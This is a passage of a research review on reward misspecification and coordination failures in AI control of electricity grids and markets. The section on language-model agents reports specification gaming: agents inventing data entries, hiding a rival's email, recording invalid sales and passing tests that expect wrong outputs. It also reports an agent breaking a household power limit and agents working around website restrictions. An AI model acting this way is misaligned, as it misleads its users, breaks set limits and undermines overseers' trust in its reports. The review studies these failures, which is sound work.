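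These examples show that the rules allow this behaviour, but not that anyone has done it. The solver had perfect foresight, whereas a real operator would sometimes pick the wrong minute and lose money. A 10 MW battery could move the Belgian price this far because the surplus was under 5 MW in both examples. Karimi Madahi and colleagues chose the quarter-hours as illustrations and give no yearly total. They did not simulate frequency, so the harm they demonstrate is extra use of reserve when the grid is most strained.

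The solver was a fixed algorithm, and a learned agent might not have found the same strategy. Earlier studies of profits from implicit balancing, including two that trained reinforcement learning agents, did not model what happens within the quarter-hour, so an agent trained in such a simulator could not learn to move the price in the seventh minute. A more realistic simulator would make a better trading agent and also give it more to exploit.

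### Reward weights in building and grid simulators

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, so researchers usually train controllers in simulators. CityLearn simulates groups of buildings with batteries and heating, and Sinergym simulates the heating and cooling of a building in detail. In Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE developed, a controller reconfigures a power network to keep its lines within their limits. In all three, someone has to combine several goals into a single reward.

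The usual method is to add them up with weights. By default, the simulator in *SINERGYM* (2024) combines energy use and discomfort, and the user chooses how much each counts. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, used a similar formula for eight simulated rooms or zones in Morocco:

reward = −ω × λ_E × P − (1 − ω) × λ_T × Σ c(T)

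P is the power drawn for heating and cooling, c(T) is how many degrees a zone is below 20°C or above 26°C, and the sum covers all eight zones. The weight ω sets the balance between energy and comfort, and the two λ terms put them on comparable scales.

The formula penalizes temperatures above 26°C but does not forbid them. Letting one zone drift a degree further out of range raises the reward whenever it saves more power than (1 − ω)λ_T / (ωλ_E). If this threshold is 500 watts, for example, the controller earns a higher reward by leaving a zone two degrees too hot whenever that saves more than 1,000 watts.

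Ziadi and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, on this reward and compared them with simple rules over a simulated year:

| Controller | Energy used | Time steps with any zone out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

Both learners had the same reward, yet one mostly improved comfort and the other mostly saved energy. Setting the reward's weights therefore does not fully determine the trade-off between the two. SAC did worst in a 16-square-metre zone that holds up to eight people, where the temperature was out of range by 10,713 degree-hours, or 1.2 degrees averaged over every hour of the year. Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to how quickly a crowded room heats up. The reward gave SAC no extra incentive to prevent it, because it penalised each degree of discomfort equally whether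 the room held eight people or none.

Both learners beat the fixed rules on energy and comfort, so it would be too strong to call this reward hacking. However, the comparison may overstate the learners' advantage, because the rules are designed to let unoccupied rooms drift to 18°C or 27°C, and the comfort score counts that as a failure.

Whether a learned controller beats an ordinary one can also depend on the weights used to judge it. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) trained controllers with a weight of 0.1 on energy, then rescored them at higher weights without retraining. Above a certain weight, default control scored better, so a building owner who puts enough weight on energy would prefer it. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) describes higher comfort violation in one of its results as "ultimately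 profitable for the agent".

Other rewards replace the intended quantity with one that is easier to score. A neighbourhood's daily peak is known only at the end of the day, but a learner needs feedback every hour. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (2024) therefore gave one controller a reward that penalised high demand as a stand-in for peaks. Such a penalty can favour a schedule with a higher peak. If it is one point for every kilowatt above 10 in each hour, ten hours at 12 kW incur 20 points, while a single hour at 25 kW incurs 15.

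Batteries wear out with use, but a reward based only on trading profit omits this cost. If wear costs £10 per MWh cycled, a controller that trades on a £4 per MWh price difference adds £4 to its reward for each MWh but loses its owner £6. The reward in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) subtracts a cost for wear and a penalty for attempts to charge or discharge beyond the battery's limits.

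Network controllers need a similar penalty for overloads. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the rewards that designers have used. One controller from 2020 lost 200 points if the simulated grid failed. For each overloaded line, it also lost 50 points times the fraction by which the flow exceeded the limit. The penalty for a line 10 percent over its limit was 5 points per step, so forty such steps carried the same penalty as a grid failure. This calculation ignores a separate term for the margins left on the lines. The designers chose the 50-point weight, and an engineer responsible for a real line might choose a very different one.

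There are few documented failures in these simulators, and discomfort is the best documented. It is hard to find published cases of excess battery cycling, of overloads traced to badly chosen weights, or of a learner exploiting a bug in a grid simulator.

This absence is weak evidence that such failures do not happen, because researchers usually fix a bad reward before they publish. *MERLIN* (2023), for example, tested many combinations of weights and exponents for a CityLearn battery reward, ran each three times on six buildings, and kept the combination that gave the lowest electricity cost and emissions. The rejected rewards may have produced odd behaviour that the researchers had no reason to report.

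Simulators also rule out some failures. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test tasks for network control, includes safety constraints based on system operators' expertise, and *CityLearn v2* (2024) calculates discomfort after each run even if the reward omitted it. Elsewhere in machine learning, much of the evidence is still anecdotal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding surprising solutions, 16 of them newly documented, and notes that such stories mostly circulate informally.

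### When a stronger learner does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger learners exploit flaws that weaker ones miss. They built nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. The settings were road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game; none involved a power grid. For each proxy, they trained controllers with neural networks of different sizes.

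In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Three of the five came from a simulated highway, and each has a counterpart in electricity:

| Flaw | On the highway | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for discomfort |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed in place of travel time | Hourly demand in place of the daily peak |
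| Too narrow a view | Speed measured only near a junction | Profit that leaves out a full line |

The learner given average speed as its objective controlled cars joining the highway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge the cars with little disruption. Larger ones stopped them on the side road, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average travel time, because the stopped cars made no progress.

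This change was abrupt, as it was in four of the five cases. An engineer who tested gradually larger networks would have seen the true reward hold up until it suddenly dropped. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have given little warning either, because in most cases the two remained strongly correlated even as the larger networks did worse.

Pan and colleagues made learners stronger by training them longer as well as by making them larger. In the game, they wanted a plane to survive while moving smoothly, but set the penalty for jerky movement too low. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When the reward was instead for surviving without shooting, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock ran.

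Some of these results depend heavily on what counts as the true reward. The insulin controller's proxy was the patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the larger networks used extra insulin that cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance would not consider that a failure. Grid controllers have the same problem because the battery's owner, the system operator and the bill payer want different things.

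The experiment's main lesson for electricity is that upgrading a controller can expose flaws in its objective. Four of the nine flawed proxies did no harm as networks grew. But if a trading reward has worked for years with a simple optimiser, that does not show that it will still work when the owner installs a better one or lets the battery change its output every minute instead of every half-hour.

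### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has more ways to satisfy an instruction badly because it can write files, fill in forms and choose which tools to use. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models that work through a problem before answering. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want:

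| Task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from angry customers |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the task file was empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing a test that expects a wrong output |
| Hard coding problems | Passing a test that expects a wrong output |
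| Quiz with a scoring hint | Giving a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Choice of two actions | Taking the improper action because it carries a high reward |

Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the study's findings about causes matter more now than its ranking.

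Reinforcement learning was the clearest cause of gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent of its earlier rate. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, possibly because much of the training used coding problems. Allowing more reasoning also raised the rate in all six models tested, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them.

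Instructions helped when they were specific to the problem. Telling models to skip any data entry task they could not complete reduced gaming in that setting to below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. A direct ban on the specific trick brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but had less effect in the coding setting. A battery owner would need to know about a trick before writing such a ban.

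Most of these tests make the shortcut obvious, so they measure how often a model takes a shortcut but give little evidence of whether it could find one in a long set of market rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rewrote 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to maximise its score in a simulation of each. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61 percent of those that lawmakers later closed.

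That figure overstates what training added. Before this training, the same model found 54 percent when Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of answers from it. Its earlier training data may also have included the real loopholes, since they are public. Each successful exploit also became a new prohibition, which pushed the model to look for another. The simulation was a second language model following written rules, so the result shows that models can propose plausible loopholes, but not that the loopholes would earn money.

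The closest test to grid flexibility is at the household level. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on scheduling a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger using archived half-hourly British electricity prices. The models did well on ordinary days. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest possible schedule in every run that used structured commands.

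The results changed when the cheapest schedule broke a rule. In one scenario the household could draw at most 9 kW. The charger uses 7.4 kW, so it could not run alongside either of the other appliances. GPT-4o-mini broke this limit every time, even when told that hard limits took priority over cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to it in every run. When a user's instruction conflicted with a deadline, GPT-4o-mini always followed the instruction. The schedules that broke these constraints cost on average 153 percent less than the best permitted ones. Savings can exceed 100 percent because electricity prices sometimes go negative.

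The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini as the best model for some further tests, using a rule set in advance that looked first at success on ordinary days. Anyone choosing a home energy agent by its savings could easily make the same choice.

Some of the failures were mistakes rather than gaming. In a scenario with no time to spare, Claude and Gemini correctly explained that the car had to be ready by 06:30, then started charging half an hour too late. When no schedule could meet the request, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 sometimes invented one. Such mistakes don't benefit the agent. GPT-4o-mini may also have broken its limit by mistake, although doing so happened to save money. Jonah and colleagues report a more basic problem in an earlier home energy test, *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), where two of the three models could schedule single appliances but failed to coordinate all three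 appliances.

Tests on the network itself have so far mostly measured competence. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) checks, among other things, whether agents studying possible equipment failures stop too early and support their claims with evidence. *Grid-Agent* (2025) scores agents on how many violations of network limits each action clears. Disconnecting customers can clear several violations at once, so this score would be a poor guide on its own, but the study also includes a preference for avoiding disconnections.

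In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that agents running on its own models had also worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping.

How far these findings apply to grid control depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learners that tune an existing controller, choose its targets or replace it. A language model that only passes a customer's wishes to a trusted solver has little opportunity to invent a reading or ignore a power limit. A model that files meter data, declares a battery's availability or writes the solver's objective has opportunities similar to those in the data entry and sales tests.

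The coding results probably overstate the risk for an agent with no training in electricity, because gaming rose much less outside coding. That would change if a trading firm trained a language model directly on its profits. The model would then learn from the same kind of signal that led the solver to discharge in the seventh minute, and it could also read the settlement rules.

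## Simulations of many controllers reacting to the same signal

The solver that moved the Belgian price in the seventh minute was acting alone in the market. Real batteries react to the same price as many others, and together they can turn a shortage into a larger surplus, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Simulations built on market data can estimate how large a fleet has to be before its combined reaction costs more than it saves. Reports from system operators can show whether this has happened.

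### Belgian batteries and a one-minute price

Elia, the Belgian system operator, publishes an imbalance price every minute and encourages firms to react to it through implicit balancing, so that it needs less reserve. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Max Bruninx and colleagues simulated what happens as more batteries do so. For each minute of 2023, their simulator goes through four steps:

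1. It adds the batteries' response to the imbalance that Belgium actually recorded.
2. The operator corrects what remains with the cheapest reserve, taken from the real bids of that year.
3. A formula converts the reserve used so far in the quarter-hour into a price.
4. The batteries receive that price about two minutes late and react to it.

Each battery follows a fixed rule that discharges it at full power above one price, charges it at full power below another, and otherwise leaves it idle. It stores enough energy for two hours at full power and has a limit on how often it can cycle. Bruninx and colleagues set the price thresholds using 2022 data, for owners with different attitudes to risk. The rule does not adapt with experience, use price forecasts or account for the battery's own effect on the market.

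With 200 MW of batteries, balancing cost about 12.5 percent less than with none, and large imbalances became rarer. Above 200 MW, the batteries overshot more often, and the operator had to pay for reserve to offset the excess. From about 450 MW upwards, balancing cost more than with no batteries.

The batteries still made a profit at that point. Profit per megawatt fell steeply until the fleet reached about 200 MW and only slowly afterwards, so every owner had a reason to keep reacting after the fleet had begun to do harm. Because the controllers follow a fixed rule, the result concerns the incentive and provides little evidence about learning. A learning controller rewarded with the same profit might time its actions better, but the reward would give it no incentive to stop reacting.

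In fleets with at least 100 MW of batteries, the most risk-averse owners earned more per megawatt than moderately cautious ones. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the most risk-averse owners' wider thresholds kept their batteries idle when overshoot was likely. When most of the capacity belonged to owners who cared only about average profit, balancing costs rose much further.

The 450 MW figure is specific to this model and comes on top of whatever implicit balancing real firms were already doing in 2023. The simulator also omits the reserve that Belgium has since begun to share with its neighbours, which would probably make overshoot cheaper to correct.

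### How a 15-minute average hides the swings

As the simulated fleet grew, the imbalances in individual minutes changed markedly, but the 15-minute averages used for settlement hardly changed. Suppose the country alternates each minute between a 150 MW shortage and a 150 MW surplus, starting with a shortage. Over 15 minutes it is short eight times and in surplus seven times, so the average is a shortage of 10 MW. Elia's formula sets a neutral price when the average is within 25 MW of balance. The firms that caused the swings therefore face no special charge, although the operator has had to reverse its reserves every minute.

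Averaging can also keep batteries discharging for too long. If the country is 100 MW short for the first ten minutes of a quarter-hour and the batteries then push it into a surplus of 100 MW for the last five, the average is still a shortage of 33 MW. The formula therefore prices the whole quarter-hour as a shortage, which rewards batteries for discharging until it ends.

Elia has proposed two other formulas, and Bruninx and colleagues tested both. The existing one has a sudden jump, because the price switches from the neutral value to the cost of reserve as soon as the average imbalance passes 25 MW. The first alternative smooths this jump by blending the two prices. As simulated, the neutral price has a weight of

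e^(−(imbalance/25)⁴)

This is 97 percent at an imbalance of 10 MW, 37 percent at 25 MW and 2 percent at 35 MW.

The second alternative makes extreme prices less common. When the country is short, the existing formula uses the higher of the average price of automatic reserve and the price of the most expensive manual reserve. If Elia uses 95 MWh of automatic reserve at €100 and 5 MWh of manual reserve at €400, the price is €400 per MWh. The alternative averages the two prices, weighted by volume, which gives €115 per MWh.

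With a small fleet, the existing and smoothed formulas kept costs lower, probably because their sharper prices led more batteries to respond. From 300 MW upwards, the volume-weighted formula was cheapest, probably because its milder prices led fewer batteries to respond at once. But costs followed the same general pattern under all three, so a better formula would delay the problem without solving it.

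### What system operators have seen

Belgium's own experience has been largely good. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), written for the Swedish research body Energiforsk, traces it back to 2012. Before then, imbalance prices gave firms little reason to help balance the grid, and some that happened to be helping during a large imbalance would return to their schedules and make it worse.

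After Belgium introduced a single imbalance price in January 2012, small power plants that heat greenhouses began to follow Elia's published figures, although no one had planned this, and provided up to 200 MW of support. Belgium has added about 14,000 MW of renewable generation since 2009, yet its imbalances are back at their 2009 level and its contracted reserve has stayed stable. These are largely Elia's own figures, and they do not separate the effects of implicit balancing and better forecasts.

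Tolstrup and colleagues describe battery overshoot as a future challenge for Belgium and report no measured case. A battery can wait until the last minutes of the quarter-hour, when the price is more certain, and then discharge in a short burst. Elia is considering limits on how quickly batteries may change their output.

The Netherlands has already seen an overreaction. Its system operator, TenneT, also publishes live balancing data and allows implicit balancing (TenneT, *Balancing markets*). In November 2024, TenneT reported persistent swings of up to 1,000 MW in the reserve it was using and attributed them to fast reactions to this data. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) quotes TenneT's warning of a risk to "the system stability of the entire continent".

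The Dutch swings occurred despite the safeguard that applies when the operator has to use reserve in both directions. The safeguard is meant to discourage firms from turning a shortage into a surplus or the reverse (Doucet, 2023).

TenneT responded by increasing the data delay from two minutes to five, adding reserves, redesigning its own automatic controller, and seeking to limit how fast equipment changes its output. A proposed change to the Dutch grid code, *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen* (2025), would require larger generating units to change output at between 1 and 20 percent of capacity per minute. Lips and Lens note that it is unknown how the firms decide when to react, so the Dutch case shows that real firms overreact together but not that learned control is responsible.

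Germany does not formally allow implicit balancing and publishes no official live signal, but firms appear to do it anyway. Doucet calls this "under-cover" balancing and says firms can predict when it will be profitable from how reserves are being used. Germany's wind and solar capacity has grown sixfold since 2008, while the reserve it contracts has halved. Tolstrup and colleagues say that researchers mostly attribute this to active intraday trading, cooperation between the country's four system operators and better forecasts, with implicit balancing as a possible further cause. They report no German overreaction like the Dutch one.

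### When helping the country overloads a local line

A response that is the right size for the country can still be too large for the local network. In *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) simulated fleets of electric cars on a real distribution network in the northern Netherlands. Software for each fleet bought energy the day before, then recalculated the most profitable charging plan every quarter-hour using 25 possible paths for the imbalance price.

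When the country had a large surplus of electricity, the imbalance price fell far below zero, and every fleet could earn money by charging more than it had planned. They all did so at around 1 am and 2 am and overloaded the line connecting the local network to the wider grid. The pricing gap and the coordination gap both contributed, because the national price did not account for the local line and each fleet ignored what the others would do.

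Over a simulated year, the line exceeded its limit for 86 hours. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to simultaneous reactions, but the results of their own remedy cast some doubt on that. Removing most of the reward for implicit balancing in the congested area prevented every overload in a three-day example, but only 10 to 13 of the 86 hours over the full year. Many of the other overloads may have arisen because the fleets had already bought electricity for the same cheap hours the day before.

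Dutch network operators recorded unexpected peaks at several substations between mid-2023 and early 2024, some lasting for hours. Nguyen and colleagues list implicit balancing as one possible cause, along with forecasting errors and the national operator's use of local reserves. Nobody has established how much each contributed.

### Car chargers and cheap tariffs

Cars can also start charging together because of a tariff that their owners have known about for months. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) took charging sessions from a real pilot and simulated them as if electricity became cheaper at midnight. Each car waited until midnight if it could still finish in time, then charged at full power. The resulting peaks were sharper than those without the tariff, and on several days of one week they were considerably higher. The simulation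 assumed that every driver who could wait would do so, but some would forget or ignore the cheaper rate.

Field data suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. In *Smart charging without rebound peaks*, Lion Hirth reviews six studies based on experiments or smart-meter data. Five of them found that price-responsive charging created a new peak in the local network.

Hirth's simulation of 100 German households on one local network in 2025 shows how much the size of this peak depends on the price. Before any cars respond to prices, demand peaks at about 143 kW on winter evenings. Half of the households then get a car that charges at up to 11 kW in the cheapest available hours. If all 50 cars charge at full power in the same hour, they draw 550 kW.

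Hirth first fixed the prices in advance, as 34 of the 38 earlier simulations in the review had done. Hirth then let charging across the country raise the price in popular hours, and recalculated prices and charging until no owner could save money by moving to another hour. The cars could also sell energy back to the grid, so there are two peaks to compare. The figures allow for the growth in total consumption:

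| | Prices fixed in advance | Prices that respond to charging |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand from the grid | +260% | +5% |
| Peak supply to the grid | +115% | −6% |

*The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations overstate the peaks from home batteries for the same reason.

The 5 percent figure assumes that electricity retailers, when they buy power, correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond. Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that they do not do this yet. The figure also assumes that cars are spread evenly across the country. A wealthy street with far more electric cars than average can still overload its transformer, because its demand hardly affects the national price. A tariff that always becomes cheap at midnight does not respond to demand, however many cars start charging then.

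### Morning heating and the rebound after an event

Heating can create a peak even without a price signal. Suppose 1,000 homes have 3 kW heat pumps that run 40 percent of the time overnight, for an average load of 1.2 MW. If every thermostat's set temperature rises at 06:00, all the heat pumps run continuously until the homes are warm, and the load jumps to 3 MW. A shared factory setting would be enough to cause this, without any coordination between the owners.

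A demand response event can also create a new peak in the evening, as with the water heaters earlier. Suppose an aggregator switches those heat pumps off from 17:00 to 18:00, which saves 1.2 MWh, and they later need 80 percent of that energy to warm the homes again. If they all restart at 18:00, the load is 3 MW for about half an hour, two and a half times its usual level. If the aggregator is paid only for the reduction during the event, it is paid for the full 1.2 MWh, with no deduction for the new peak.

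Restarting the homes in stages helps less than one might expect. If a quarter of them restart every 15 minutes from 18:00, the load still reaches about 2.55 MW, because the later groups are colder and the recovery periods overlap.

### Random start delays

Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes by default, so that they don't all start at exactly the same time. The maximum must be adjustable to 30 minutes, and drivers can override the delay.

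A million chargers drawing 7 kW each would add 7,000 MW of demand to the national grid at once if they all started at midnight. Spreading their start times evenly over ten minutes would limit the increase to about 12 MW per second, which would give other equipment time to respond.

However, a ten-minute delay hardly lowers the peak. If each car charges for two hours, all of them are charging at ten past midnight, and the load is the same 7,000 MW. The start times have to be spread over a period much longer than a typical charge to lower the peak. If they were spread over six hours, only about a third of the cars would charge at once, for a load of about 2,300 MW. The British rule therefore protects the grid's frequency much better than it protects a local transformer.

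The case for the rule rests mainly on this kind of arithmetic. Published measurements of British charging before and after the rule took effect are hard to find. The same delay would be a disadvantage for equipment that must respond quickly in an emergency, as the earlier work on thermostats found.

### Trading agents that copy one another

In the cases so far, many controllers respond to a shared signal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a different process, in which trading agents follow each other. The imagined grid has AI agents at every level, from household appliances to trading between countries.

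In their example, several trading bots interpret a small piece of news as a reason to buy electricity, and the purchases raise the price slightly. Other bots, which follow price trends, then buy as well. The trade press reports the rise, which attracts more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation and a shock makes it collapse. Each price increase gives buyers a reason to buy more. When too many batteries discharge, by contrast, the price falls, which gives them a reason to stop, though possibly too late.

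This argument is conceptual, and no simulation or market data is given to test it. Darius and colleagues cite research that found herding in energy markets during oil price swings and financial crises. But a trader can store oil and sell it next month, whereas electricity for 17:00 tomorrow has to be used at that time. A trader who bought it only because the price was rising must sell it before then or accept the imbalance price. A bubble in next-day electricity would therefore be short, although one in contracts for next winter could last longer.

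The trigger for the buying in the example is also awkward, because an optimistic forecast of renewable generation would normally lower electricity prices and be a reason to sell. A forecast of unusually little wind would make more sense.

Darius and colleagues accept that capable trading agents would not follow a trend indefinitely, but argue that even a temporary episode could cause harm. Some agents might also bet against the trend. Darius and colleagues expect a mixture of agents following and opposing the trend to produce chaotic swings, but without a model it is just as plausible that the agents opposing it would calm the market. Much depends on how much trading follows recent prices and how much follows forecasts of supply and demand, and they estimate neither.

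### Controllers that anticipate one another

Bruninx and colleagues suggest encouraging firms to account for their own effect on the price and for other firms' reactions. The earlier example of forty batteries and a 100 MW shortage shows that both are necessary.

Suppose the reward for each megawatt is proportional to the shortage that remains. If one operator discharges q MW and the others discharge Q MW in total, its profit is proportional to

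q × (100 − Q − q)

An operator that accounts for its own effect but expects the others to do nothing sets Q to zero and calculates a best choice of 50 MW. If all forty reason this way, they overshoot just as badly as before. If each instead correctly expects the other thirty-nine to make the same calculation, the best choice is 100/41, or about 2.4 MW. Together they then supply 97.6 MW and do not overshoot.

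Hirth's 5 percent result relies on the similar assumption that everyone's expectations are correct. Lips and Lens tested a harder case, in which a power station failure leaves the grid 200 MW short and two firms each have 150 MW available. Each firm must use all of its capacity or none, so the shortage shrinks to 50 MW if one firm acts and becomes a 100 MW surplus if both do.

A firm gains g if it acts alone and loses l if both act. The best outcome is for one to act and the other to hold back, but neither knows which role to take. If they choose at random, the balance point is the probability p at which acting earns nothing on average:

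(1 − p) × g = p × l, so p = g/(g + l)

The probability that both firms act is then p². When they decide ten minutes after the failure, p is 71 percent under German pricing with slow equipment, so together they overreact about half the time.

Lips and Lens also simulated firms that play repeatedly and learn from their profits. The table gives the chance of an overreaction for the same German case:

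| Decision time after the failure | Random choice at the balance point | Learners that sometimes try the other action | Learners that always take the action that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 22% | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 minutes | 45% | 23.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 25.5% | 0.1% |

Learners that always chose the action that looked best nearly always settled into a pattern where one acted and the other did not. Those that kept experimenting continued to overreact and had no financial reason to change. Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in implicit balancing. Their results support this only if the firms' choices retain some randomness, which Lips and Lens consider realistic for both people and machine learning.

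Later decisions caused more overreactions, probably because the system had already been short for most of the quarter-hour. An overreaction in the last few minutes no longer turned the total into a surplus, so the firms lost less from it. Lips and Lens therefore warn that TenneT's longer data delay could be counterproductive. Nguyen and colleagues report that quarter-hours needing reserve in both directions became much more common after the change. This increase fits the warning, but it also made implicit balancing riskier for firms and may have discouraged some of them.

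Real batteries can run at partial power, so two real firms would probably coordinate better than they do in the model. But a real market has many more than two firms, and none of them can see how much its competitors are about to discharge. A system operator can supply some of the missing information, and Elia plans to publish price forecasts partly to avoid oscillations. Lips and Lens also suggest a communication channel that would let firms take turns. Competition authorities might object, because firms could also use it to agree on prices.

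## Experiments with bidding agents that learn to keep prices high

Learning agents may not need to communicate to keep prices high. In several experiments, software has learned by trial and error alone to do something that looks very much like *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Economists disagree about how much of this is really coordination.

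### Why holding back can pay

Suppose two operators own the only batteries in a market. Buying power at night raises the night price, and selling it in the evening lowers the evening price. The gap between the two prices starts at £120 per MWh and shrinks by £1 for every MWh the operators cycle in total. As before, prices equal the cost of the generation that the batteries use or replace, and the batteries lose no energy.

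| MWh cycled by each operator | Price gap | Daily profit of each | Total saving in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | £0 | £0 | £7,200 |
| 40 and 40 | £40 | £1,600 | £6,400 |
| 30 and 30 | £60 | £1,800 | £5,400 |
| 45 and 30 | £45 | £2,025 and £1,350 | about £6,190 |

When both cycle 40 MWh, neither can earn more by changing its own volume. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, the usual benchmark for competition among a few firms. If both cut back to 30 MWh, each earns £200 a day more. But either could then raise its volume to 45 MWh and earn another £225 a day, at the other's expense.

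An operator who cared only about today would take the £225. One who expected the rival to respond by going back to 40 MWh for good would gain £225 once and lose £200 on every later day. If a pound tomorrow is worth δ pounds today, holding back pays when

200 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 225

which requires δ to be at least 0.53. Any ordinary business values tomorrow's money more highly than that. So holding back can be rational, as long as each operator remembers what the other did and expects retaliation.

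### Finding it by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could find such an arrangement on its own. They used *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table of scores, one for each action in each situation. After every action it updates a single score:

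new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The program usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, and it does so less often over time.

The experiment simulated two firms selling similar products in a market unrelated to electricity. Each firm's pricing program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both firms had set in the previous period. Each program therefore faced 225 possible situations and kept a score for every price in each one, 3,375 scores in all. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

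To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the profit the firms earn, π_N their profit in the Nash equilibrium and π_M their profit if they priced as a single monopoly. A score of zero means competition and one means full collusion. In the battery example, operators earning £1,700 each would score 0.5. Across a wide range of learning settings, the trained programs averaged between 0.7 and 0.9.

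High profits alone could come from bad learning, so the researchers also forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm then cut its price too, and in most cases both prices returned to their original levels within five to seven periods. The firm that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that had no memory, or gave little weight to future profit, priced close to the competitive level, as expected from the arithmetic above. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

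### Fleets of batteries

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied the question in electricity storage. In an early version of the work, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, a few competing companies each run a fleet of batteries on behalf of many households. Each company has its own Q-learning program, which uses past market prices and its own payoffs to learn when to buy and sell. This is harder than setting a price because the program has no information about its rivals' actions, and selling energy now leaves less to sell later.

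The programs nevertheless soon reached outcomes that looked collusive, with higher profits and consumers worse off. Abada and Lambin then tried several remedies. One was to add a player that aimed to benefit society as a whole, such as a battery run by a regulator, but this made no significant difference.

The two-battery example suggests one possible reason. If a public battery cycles 20 MWh a day, the price gap shrinks, and two colluding operators would respond by cutting their own volumes from 30 to 25 MWh each. Their combined cut of 10 MWh would offset half of the public battery's contribution.

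Giving each small unit its own independent program worked better, as did adding a market participant that steered the programs away from collusion while they were still learning. *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, a Harvard thesis, retested the socially minded player in Abada and Lambin's model and confirmed that it does not help. A tax or a scheme of rewards and penalties looked more promising.

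Splitting up the fleets has drawbacks too. In the Belgian simulations, many small controllers that did not account for one another's actions produced the overshoot.

### Coordination, or a failure to learn?

Abada and Lambin suspected that their programs had explored too little. The battery example shows how too little exploration could keep prices high. Suppose two programs without memory can each choose only 30 or 40 MWh. At first both mostly choose 40, and each records that 40 earns about £1,600. Then they happen to choose 30 on the same few days, each records £1,800, and both keep choosing 30.

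Against a rival that stays at 30, choosing 40 would now earn £2,000. But each program can correct its outdated score for 40 only by trying 40 again. If each try moves the score a tenth of the way towards the latest profit, it takes seven tries to lift it above £1,800. If exploration ends sooner, both programs permanently hold back by staying at 30, although neither threatens the other or has any means of retaliating.

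In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue that too little exploration by learning programs can explain much of what looks like collusion. They analyse two memoryless Q-learners and find that they do not end up cooperating if they keep exploring at a constant rate forever, but can get stuck cooperating if exploration fades too quickly. They also simulate firms that choose how much to produce, using programs that still explore 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the time at the end of training, and find less cooperation at higher exploration rates.

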